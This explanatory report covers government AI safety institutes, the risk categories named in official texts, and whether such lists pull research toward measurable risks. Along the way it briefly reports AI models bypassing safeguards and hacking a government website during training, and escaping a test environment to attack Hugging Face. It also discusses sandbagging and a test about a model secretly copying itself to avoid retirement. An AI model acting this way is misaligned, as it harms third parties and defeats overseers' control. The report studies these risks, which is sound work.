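# Codified AI risk categories, the agendas of government AI institutes, and the pull toward measurable risks

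## What do AI safety institutes do, and what is a codified risk category?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon set up their own. In the same years, lawmakers, ministers and summit delegations began naming particular AI risks in official texts. Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, and loss of human control over AI systems recur in these texts. A risk that an official text lists by name is a codified risk category, or named risk for short. It is an open question whether such lists pull government research toward dangers that are easy to test for and away from others that may matter as much.

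### The institutes and their work

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a £100 million body that the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate on the most advanced models and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 1 and 2 November, the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. On the second day, the government launched the taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which its press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described as the world's first. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and now has its third name, the Center for Advancing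 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups it with the British and American ones as a "first wave" of institutes with technical staff, a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory power. The European Union's AI Office also treats model testing as core work, but it is a regulator. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the US commerce secretary launched an international network of such bodies. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists ten initial members, including Kenya, South Korea and Australia.

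AISI is the clearest example of an institute's daily work, since in 2024 it was the only first-wave institute that had published substantial work on concrete tests. It tests leading models before and after companies release them, and had begun pre-release testing by the time of *AI Safety Institute's third progress report*, in February 2024. In 2023 developers pledged to give the taskforce "priority access", but the agreements remain voluntary, so testing depends on the companies' consent. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from the month before that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. An institute's agenda therefore depends partly on what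 access developers and their home government allow.

The UK government's founding paper for AISI, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It also states that AISI would not be a regulator, designate any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. Advising ministers follows from the mission, and the institute has close ties to them. According to the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

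AISI also researches safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, largely by trying to defeat them. It funds outside research too. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced a £5 million programme in March 2025, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. AISI's work extends beyond weapons and hacking. Its current list of research areas includes cyber misuse, safeguards, "human influence" (how AI might sway people's views) and "societal resilience" (how society copes as AI spreads through critical sectors).

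### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to the people who use it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs alone from tests of what happens when a person uses the model. In its biology example, the worry is that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the evaluator picks an outcome to stand in for it, such as the model being able to supply a technically sound protocol for making a dangerous agent. The evaluator then picks something countable to stand in for that outcome, such as the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. A high score shows that the model has the information, but not whether an attacker could have used it or could have found it with a search engine.

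Uplift studies are meant to close some of that gap. Researchers give the same task to people with and without access to an AI model and compare how they do. If the AI group finishes faster or succeeds more often, the model has lowered the barrier to misuse. If that group produces something more dangerous than anyone could have managed unaided, the model has raised the ceiling on harm. Differences between participants can make the model's effect hard to detect. CSET cites a January 2024 study of biological attack planning by RAND, a US research organisation, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. The models in that study are long out of date, so its result is little guide to current ones, but variation between participants is still a problem for uplift studies. A study of planning also doesn't show whether participants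 could carry out their plans.

Evaluators also distinguish a capability, which is what a model can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, uses this distinction. The capabilities it lists include offensive hacking, self-replication and evading human oversight. The propensities include discriminatory bias, a tendency to hallucinate, collusion with other AI systems, and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

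Capability and propensity call for different tests. To test for a capability, evaluators try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, better prompts and extra training, a practice called elicitation. Success shows that the model has the capability, provided the answer had not leaked into its training data, but failure may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. Propensity is harder to establish because it concerns how the model behaves without this effort, across the range of situations it will meet in use, and a model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently during the test. Capability tests have a similar problem, since a model could deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging.

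### The four risks

The Code lists four "specified systemic risks". Signatories must always assess these four, as CSET explains in its guide to the Code, and must also look for others. The Code's definitions are fuller than most and serve well as working definitions.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The category covers AI that enables attacks or accidents with such materials, in particular by making weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive. The standard example would be a chatbot that gives a working protocol for a dangerous pathogen to a person with no laboratory training.

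Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. AI could enable such attacks by automatically finding software flaws. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites as a precaution after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The category is meant to cover cases where an attacker finds such flaws first.

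In the Code, loss of control means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The same newspaper report describes a small-scale case that emerged in September 2026. During training, an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Nobody had directed it to do that, so the case meets part of the definition. Whether it amounts to loss of control in the full sense depends on how readily people could stop and correct the model. This category depends far more on propensity than the weapons categories do. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, says it is unknown how fast control-undermining capabilities will advance and, separately, whether AI systems would use them. It also reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, the risk will become significant.

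Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. For example, a political campaign would be manipulating voters if it used thousands of chatbots to hold long, friendly conversations with them, each tailored to the voter's worries, without disclosing that it was behind the chatbots, even if every message were true.

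The categories overlap. AISI lists manipulating humans under "autonomy", alongside self-copying, because a system trying to escape control might manipulate its overseers. A persuasion experiment could therefore count toward harmful manipulation or loss of control, and anyone tallying an institute's work by category has to decide which.

### Degrees of codification

Codifying a risk means naming it in a text that somebody is expected to act on. How much force this has depends on the text.

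A risk category written into a statute has the most force, since regulators and courts can enforce it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk", which it defines broadly enough to include public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Some legislation is more specific. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly addresses loss of control, as does a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, though that bill will have no legal force unless it passes.

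A code of practice fills in the details of a statute, and the four specified risks come from such a code. The drafting chairs, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, call the Code a "voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. A developer that declines to sign must meet its duties under the Act another way. The chairs assumed when drafting that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties.

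A ministerial remit is an instruction from government to one of its own bodies, and ministers can change it without asking the legislature. AISI's founding paper set out four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that malicious actors could misuse, societal impacts, the security of the systems, and loss of control. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* page, the US institute is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it evaluates threats to national security.

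Summit declarations and company commitments carry even less force. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, records that the signatories were "especially concerned" about areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, but it sets no penalty for ignoring them. A company commitment is a developer's own promise, such as a policy naming the dangerous capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards, and the company can rewrite it.

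This ranking measures how hard a text is to ignore. It is a poor guide to which text influences an institute, because the texts address different people. The AI Act and the Code place duties on developers, and neither instructs AISI. A remit is legally much weaker but applies directly to the staff who decide what to test. Many of the texts also contain an open-ended clause, which allows or obliges a body to consider risks the text does not name. The words "such as" in CAISSI's remit are a minimal example, and the Code's duty to look for further risks is a stronger one.

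### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The complaint that official lists narrow what governments look for contains three claims. The steering claim is that lists change what institutes do, so a different list would have produced different research. The measurability claim is that the listed risks are the ones for which tests exist or are easiest to build. The crowding-out claim is that attention to the listed risks reduces attention to other hazards. Any one of these could be true with the other two false, so each needs its own evidence.

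A list of risks can steer an institute without moving it toward measurable risks or taking staff from its existing teams. For example, a minister might add harmful manipulation, which is hard to measure, to the institute's remit and provide new money for a team to study it.

Research agendas could be pulled toward measurable risks even if the codified lists had no effect on them. AISI's founding paper proposed tests for biological and chemical misuse, cybercrime, persuasion and loss of control in November 2023, some twenty months before the Commission published the Code covering the same four risks. The Code therefore cannot have set that first agenda, although the founding paper was a remit and may itself have steered AISI. It is at least as plausible that the same experts and national security worries shaped both the lists and the research. AISI also favoured measurement early on. If people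 fear that AI models might carry out cyberattacks, resist human control or manipulate populations, it wrote on its first anniversary, "then let's measure that risk".

Other hazards can also receive less attention for reasons unrelated to a list, such as a change of government or a shortage of suitable researchers, and the work that displaces them may itself be hard to measure. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported criticism that the institutes were too narrow and might neglect fairness and bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, argued in *Safety first?* that "AI safety" should cover harms from local incidents to structural ones, and called for tests in the settings where AI is used. AISI's founding paper raised the possibility of work on "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society", so later agendas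 can be compared with it. But a small team working on such effects would not prove that other risks had crowded them out, because without the alarm about weapons and loss of control there might have been no institute to employ the team.

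## How could a list of named risks steer what an institute studies?

In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan complained that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in the behavioural sciences. The phrase alludes to an old joke about a drunk man who looks for his house key under a street lamp, although he dropped it some distance away, because the light is better there. The joke was going around by the 1920s, and a similar story about a lost ring is told of Nasreddin, a comic figure in the folklore of the Islamic world. Researchers now use the term "streetlight effect" for searching where measurement is easy instead of where the thing sought is likely to be.

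The drunk who looks for his key under the streetlight is a fool because he knows he dropped it somewhere else. AI safety institutes rarely know where the danger is. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the worst harm from AI will come from a home-made pathogen or from something slow and diffuse, such as people losing the habit of thinking without a chatbot. A searcher with no idea where the key is might sensibly start under the light, and Noam Chomsky, retelling the joke, said that science has no other choice. A critic can easily show that an institute works on hazards it can test for. To show a streetlight effect, the critic also needs some reason to think that much of the danger lies elsewhere, which is much harder to establish.

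People often confuse the streetlight effect with Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose an institute tests chatbots with 500 questions about making pathogens, and developers learn the questions and train their models to refuse exactly those. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the scores improve but the danger stays the same. In a streetlight case, the 500 questions may work perfectly, but nobody at the institute is studying, say, what chatbots do to lonely teenagers. Keeping the questions secret would help with the first problem but not the second. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticises AI evaluations on both counts, saying that developers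 can game them by training on the test data, and that current methods favour some kinds of risk and are particularly bad at assessing effects on minoritised communities.

### Who has made this argument about AI?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise the demand that governments hold off regulating AI until the evidence of harm meets a high standard. They argue that researchers gather evidence most readily on what is easy to study, so a government that waits for evidence will neglect some harms "simply because they are difficult to study". Their example is prejudice in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to say hostile things about a demographic group, but the same model still describes different groups with subtly different words and associations, which are harder to detect. They also cite a systematic study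 of benchmarks meant to assess harmlessness, which found that many of them mostly tracked a model's general capability.

Casper and colleagues support government institutes, and creating them is the first of their fifteen proposals. They describe all fifteen as "risk-agnostic". Registering models and reporting incidents, for instance, apply whatever the hazard. Their argument also fits poorly with the complaint that weapons risks get attention because they are measurable. They criticize a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of the US Congress opposed a Californian AI bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In that dispute, weapons risks were the ones that lacked evidence. A set of questions can test whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, but the mass casualties were hypothetical, so the same hazard is easier to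 measure as a capability than as a harm.

The evidence on how researchers choose their tests is better. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified 170 (81%) as testing only known risks that the designers had defined in advance. Another 33 searched for new variants of understood risks, and just two looked for dangers nobody had anticipated. Yu and colleagues say that the prompts in current benchmarks are "optimized for ease of measurement". But a known risk isn't necessarily named in an official text. Bias is among the easiest hazards to test, because a researcher can put different demographic groups into the same template sentence and compare the answers. Measurability alone therefore can't explain why an official list would include bioweapons and leave out bias.

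The streetlight effect can also operate inside a single risk category. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) object to questionnaires, a popular kind of test in which a language model reads about a situation and says what it would do. In one example, the model reads that its company will retire it tomorrow and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. A model working as an agent, with tools and access to files, would find that news in one line of an email, among lunch plans and fire safety documents. It would have to work out what the line meant, and it could actually make the copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suspect that researchers use questionnaires because they are practical, and doubt that the answers reveal much about agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum makes the same argument in a talk titled *The Streetlight Effect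 in AI Safety Assessments*. If they are right, an institute could put loss of control at the top of its list and still spend its time on tests that are easy to run but reveal little about that risk.

Naming a risk doesn't make it measurable either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators can assess certain misuse risks with enough effort, but can't robustly assess the risks from AI systems that act autonomously.

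All of this is about standards of evidence, benchmarks and test formats, and it suggests that research drifts toward what can be measured even without an official list. A list would add to that drift only if it changed what people gain by doing one kind of work instead of another.

### Why visible work draws effort away from other work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how rewarding measurable work can leave an employer worse off. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

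In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer gets a signal, usually a noisy one, about only one of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the signal. The best size for the bonus is a fraction whose numerator is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more measured and unmeasured work, respectively, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. The denominator grows with the noise in the signal and the worker's dislike of risk. If the two kinds of teaching are equally valuable and each hour spent on one takes an hour from the other, the numerator is zero and so is the best bonus. A more accurate test would not change that, because accuracy affects only the denominator.

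In a starker case, also from Holmstrom and Milgrom, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's care and attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. If there is any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all his effort into finishing on time. The model assumes that people don't dislike all work, so on a fixed wage he is still willing to do a certain amount. He doesn't mind how he divides that work, so he does as the homeowner asks, and the fixed wage is therefore better. Their other remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An institute could do something similar by giving a team that works on hard-to-measure hazards its own budget and judging it differently.

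The model is about paid agents, but institute staff draw salaries rather than a fee per test, so any reward for visible results has to come from elsewhere, such as next year's budget, a minister's praise or press coverage. If a list of risks only tells staff how to divide their time, the model gives no reason to expect distortion, because workers in it follow such instructions when they have no bonus. Distortion becomes likely when the list is also used to judge success and only some of its entries produce results that outsiders can see.

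A made-up institute shows how large the effect could be. It has 100 staff and studies two hazards, M, which is easy to measure, and H, which is hard to measure. With m people on M and h people on H, the public value of its work is 10√m + 10√h, so each extra person on a hazard adds less than the one before. Since the two hazards count equally, the best split is 50/50, which gives a public value of 141.4.

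Now suppose that ministers judge the institute by its visible results, which are 9√m + 3√h, because most work on M ends up as test scores and most work on H doesn't. The director moves people until the last person on either hazard adds the same amount of visible results. That person adds 4.5/√m on M and 1.5/√h on H, which are equal when m is nine times h. So 90 people work on M and 10 on H, and public value falls to 126.5, a loss of about 11%. Another person on H would then add three times as much public value as another person on M, but the director would get the same credit for either.

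An outsider who found the 90/10 split couldn't conclude that anything was wrong. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to study H, and work on it really is a third as productive. If so, public value is 10√m + 3.33√h, and 90/10 is the right split.

| Staff on M / H | Visible results | Public value if work on H is as productive as work on M | Public value if work on H is a third as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
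| 50 / 50 | 84.9 | 141.4 | 94.3 |
| 90 / 10 | 94.9 | 126.5 | 105.4 |

Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what ten more people working on H would find out, which is difficult because H is hard to measure. Institutes often publish only their staff split, and readers cannot detect distortion from that alone.

### Routes from a text to an agenda

A legal duty can most directly steer an institute's work when the institute is also a regulator. Staff at the EU's AI Office have to judge whether developers have met their duties under the Code of Practice. If ten developers each submitted assessments of the four specified risks, the staff would have forty assessments to read before they could consider a fifth risk. A duty on developers would affect the British and American institutes only indirectly, for example if companies wanted help with the tests the law required.

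A list of named risks can affect how an institute is funded. If a finance ministry grants money for two risks on the list, such as "biosecurity and cyber evaluations," a director who wants to spend some of it on studying emotional dependence on chatbots will need permission. Officials can also request money for named risks more easily, because they can point to a text that ministers have already approved.

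Hiring probably has the longest-lasting effects. An institute that recruits twenty virologists and security researchers because of this year's list will keep getting proposals for virology and hacking projects for some years after the list changes. Kaplan observed that a small boy given a hammer finds that everything needs pounding, and called this the law of the instrument.

Institutes also want results they can compare with each other's. The AI Safety Institute agreed with its American counterpart in April 2024 to build an "interoperable" capability. By that November the two had run several joint tests and were working together on a taxonomy of risks. In a joint test, both sides must use the same hazard, tasks and scoring method, which is simplest when the tasks have right answers. A shared list makes the hazard easy to choose. An institute working alone on an unlisted hazard has no partner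 to check its results against, so its findings may carry less weight.

The most ordinary way a list could steer research is through the reporting template. If an annual report has a heading for each named risk and one called "other", managers will want something to put under each heading. A minister will notice an empty section on cyberattacks, but probably not the lack of a section on emotional dependence.

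In all five cases, the institute could also influence the list. Officials who draft a list ask experts what to include, and experts at an institute will tend to suggest the risks they already know how to study. If a list and an agenda match, the reason may be that the institute shaped the list.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

Institutes might give most of their attention to weapons and cyberattacks because these could do the most damage. Drafters would then have named them for the same reason, and the list would not explain what institutes study. One could check this by looking for hazards that experts rate as very severe but that no official text names. If an institute works on those as much as on named hazards of similar severity, the list has little effect on the institute's agenda.

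Events can also shift an agenda without a list. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes how OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library that many developers use. Any institute might move people to cyber work after such an attack. A reaction to news would probably appear as a quick rise in related work after the event, whatever the state of the official texts.

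Ministers' politics are harder to separate from the effect of a list, because the same minister may write the remit, set the budget and choose the director. Bias is a useful test because it is easy to measure. If an institute stops studying it, the reason is probably not that it was hard to measure. The cause might be political, or the institute might have judged that bias was less severe than other risks or that another regulator should deal with it.

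An institute may also concentrate on weapons because it has information that others don't. CEPA notes that government institutes have access to national security information that the leading AI companies lack. It would then make sense for the institute to test for weapons and leave bias or loneliness to universities. To check this explanation, researchers would need to look at all public research, since hazards the institute doesn't study may be well covered elsewhere. They would also need to see whether institutes without such access choose different hazards.

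Companies' preferences matter because access to unreleased models is voluntary. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. A company worried about hacking will presumably welcome tests for it. Some of the official categories may even have come from the companies. Anthropic's scaling policy sets out the company's rules for adding safeguards as its models improve. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* describes the policy as in effect an attempt to measure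 catastrophic risk, with CBRN tasks among the indicators. One way to isolate the companies' influence is to compare the hazards an institute studies on public and unreleased models. Testing public models takes much less cooperation from the developer, so if the hazards are the same, the companies' wishes probably don't explain the choice.

Timing helps test most of these rival explanations, because a list can't have caused work that is older than it. The Code of Practice, for example, can't have caused AISI's first agenda, which came earlier. The relevant date is when the list was drafted, since staff often know what is coming months before publication and may start hiring early. Even a change that follows the list proves little if a new minister and a new budget arrived in the same month. The most informative case would be a list that changed while the minister, the budget and the news stayed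 much the same, but such cases are rare.

A comparison with another institute can make up for some of this. Suppose one institute's persuasion team grows from 5 people to 15 after harmful manipulation is added to its remit. Over the same period, the team at a similar institute with an unchanged remit grows from 5 to 9 because everyone has become more worried about persuasion. If the two teams would otherwise have grown equally, the list accounts for about six of the first team's ten new people. But institutes that run joint tests and share taxonomies influence each other, so the second team may have grown partly because of the first institute's list, in which case six is too low.

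Comparing hazards within one institute would also be useful, especially a named risk that is hard to measure, such as loss of control, with an easily measured one outside the Code's four specified risks, such as bias. Bias would get more staff if ease of measurement alone drove the agenda, and loss of control would get more if the list alone did. Under the multitask model, once a list begins to define success, named risks that are easy to measure should gain more than those that are hard to measure, and much of the gain should come at the expense of hazards whose results nobody sees.

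Headcounts will rarely be clear enough to settle this, and institutes' internal papers would be more direct evidence. The strongest evidence would be a proposal that staff had designed and costed but managers rejected because the hazard wasn't on the list.

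## Which risks do the official texts name?

On 30 October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, negotiated in talks called the Hiroshima Process. It lists seven kinds of risk, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking. Discrimination, disinformation and models that copy themselves appear further down. The Bletchley Declaration followed two days later with a shorter and looser list. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which do not single out any hazard. Each company promised to decide for itself when a "severe" risk would become intolerable.

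The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and recital 110, a paragraph of the preamble, gives examples. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance from a national standards committee, which issued the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later.

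| Text | Risks named | Legal force | Closed list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | CBRN; cyber offence; health and safety, including control of physical systems; self-replication; discrimination and privacy; disinformation and threats to democracy; chain reactions | Voluntary | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control in general; cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation in particular | Political statement | No |
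| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None | Company promises | No list |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Article 3(65): effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Recital 110: close to the G7 list | Statute; the recital only guides interpretation | No |
| China's framework, 2024 and 2025 | Among many others: bias, unreliable output, cyberattack, weapons, emotional dependence, job losses, loss of control | Guidance | No; revised after a year |
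| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Voluntary way of meeting a statutory duty | No; signatories must look for others |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting on its own; evading control | Statute with civil penalties | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Close to California's, after amendment | Statute, effective January 2027 | Yes |

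Every text that names hazards includes biology or biological weapons, cyberattack, and some form of losing control of AI. Discrimination is in the G7 code, recital 110 and the Chinese framework, but not among the EU's four specified risks or in the American statutes. The American statutes also leave out manipulation.

California's SB 53 has the narrowest definition. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model causes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage, in one of the listed ways. These are giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, and, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition wouldn't cover a lending model that unfairly refused loans to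 100,000 people and cost those applicants $2 billion in total, because the losses come from many separate refusals and discrimination is not a listed act.

The same label can also cover different dangers, so two institutes that both report work on "cyber" could be studying different things. SB 53's cyberattack clause covers only attacks the model carries out on its own, so it excludes a gang that uses a chatbot to find software flaws and then directs the attack. The EU's category covers the gang because it includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

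The legal force of the EU's Code is less clear than the table suggests. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But the Code's opening objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still saves a company the work of proving compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic publicly supported the Code in the month it was published, while Meta announced that it would not sign.

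### How the EU's list went from six risks to four

The Commission's AI Office left the drafting of the code to independent experts, who led four working groups, held workshops with developers and took written comments after each draft. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

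The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 14 November 2024. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists six risks from it: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, replied that the drafters had their priorities backwards. It argued that developers would focus their limited resources on the named risks, including weapons and loss of control, for which there was little evidence of added danger. Discrimination, which many studies had documented, came last. CDT Europe wanted that category widened and new ones added for privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.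 It also asked for narrower definitions of some existing risks. A vague ban on manipulation, for example, might suppress legitimate speech, since every political campaign tries to persuade.

CDT Europe objected that the list favoured hazards nobody had yet measured as harms over one that researchers had measured many times, which is nearly the reverse of the streetlight complaint. Events such as the emergency shutdown of websites over PHP flaws in October 2026 have since weakened its point about hacking. But in 2024, ranking hazards by evidence of harm could not have produced the first draft's list.

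The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December and cut the list to five. Automated AI research became part of "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed on the list, but only if it was "large-scale" and "illegal", two qualifiers that CDT Europe had asked the drafters to remove. The category also excluded deliberate misuse. The first draft had named disinformation as a cause of lost trust in the media, but the manipulation category now concerned large, coordinated campaigns, such as interference in elections. Privacy and sexual abuse imagery went on a separate list of risks for signatories to consider.

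The second draft also explained how the drafters had chosen the risks. Some considerations concerned the harm itself, such as how quickly it would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Three were practical: major international frameworks should already recognise the risk, existing work should have shown that "aspects of the risk can be assessed", and a developer should be able to assess it with methods that "exist or can reasonably be developed". The drafters therefore explicitly selected risks partly for measurability. The standard was low, however, since a method that could reasonably be developed was enough, and discrimination met it in December.

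In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an appendix of optional risks, where it joined privacy and abuse imagery. That left the four risks now on the compulsory list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) describes the practical consequences. Developers had to define an unacceptable level of danger only for the compulsory risks and any others they selected. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had identified, and did not have to point out omissions.

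Discrimination had already passed the drafters' own test of measurability, so something else must explain the change. The drafters gave three reasons, and critics answered each of them. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a late-March joint letter from CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights and others, quoted the chairs' wish to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that all but one of those company frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child abuse material, so the Code would have the same gap if it copied them. They suspected that the chairs were under pressure to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign. That is an accusation, but the chairs' quoted explanation shows that existing company practice influenced the list.

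The drafters also argued that harms to fundamental rights tend to appear when someone builds a product on a model, and that other laws deal with them better. CDT replied that those laws have gaps. A product can use a very capable model and still fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires assessments of fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a model developer that runs no such service does not have to do them.

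The legal argument concerned Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On 25 March, representatives of the EU institutions that had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to dispute the drafters' narrow reading. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) shows how much depends on the word "specific". If a whole category of risk had to be specific to the best models, almost nothing would count, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the risk could come from any ability the best models have, such as writing text, then discrimination and hallucination would count. On a middle reading, a risk counts when the best models make it markedly worse than weaker models do. That would include the risk from a chatbot that gave a would-be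 bomber far more help than its predecessor did, but not bias that was no worse than its predecessor's, however severe.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader law but conclude that the middle reading fits the Act best, partly because the Act identifies high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computing power. If they are right, discrimination's place on the list depends on whether it grows with capability. CDT cites 2024 research which found that larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. Those models are old, but a similar result with current ones would be a good argument for putting discrimination back on the list.

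Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out on 10 July 2025 and made some concessions to its critics. It kept the four compulsory risks, but made non-discrimination, privacy and abuse imagery examples for signatories to draw on when listing other possible risks. Discriminatory bias remained on the list of model tendencies that can cause systemic risk, and the entry on manipulation now mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. Hacker and colleagues call the outcome a compromise and doubt that developers or the AI Office will give much attention to anything beyond the four. The final list of what makes a risk systemic omits the practical considerations from December, including the one about assessment methods.

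Like civil society groups, the model-sharing company Hugging Face objected to the list of risks. It did so at the first draft and again in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third. It wanted the Code updated regularly so that developers could concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead.

### Which came first, the practice or the list?

The categories are older than the AI laws. Defence and counter-terrorism officials had used the label CBRN for decades, and AI companies and researchers were using the other names by the spring of 2023. That March, OpenAI published a safety document for GPT-4 that described tests for weapons knowledge, hacking, disinformation, bias and privacy, and an outside group's attempt to see whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind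 and some twenty co-authors, listed nine dangerous capabilities to test for, including hacking, persuasion, acquiring weapons and self-copying. It left out bias because it was about extreme harm.

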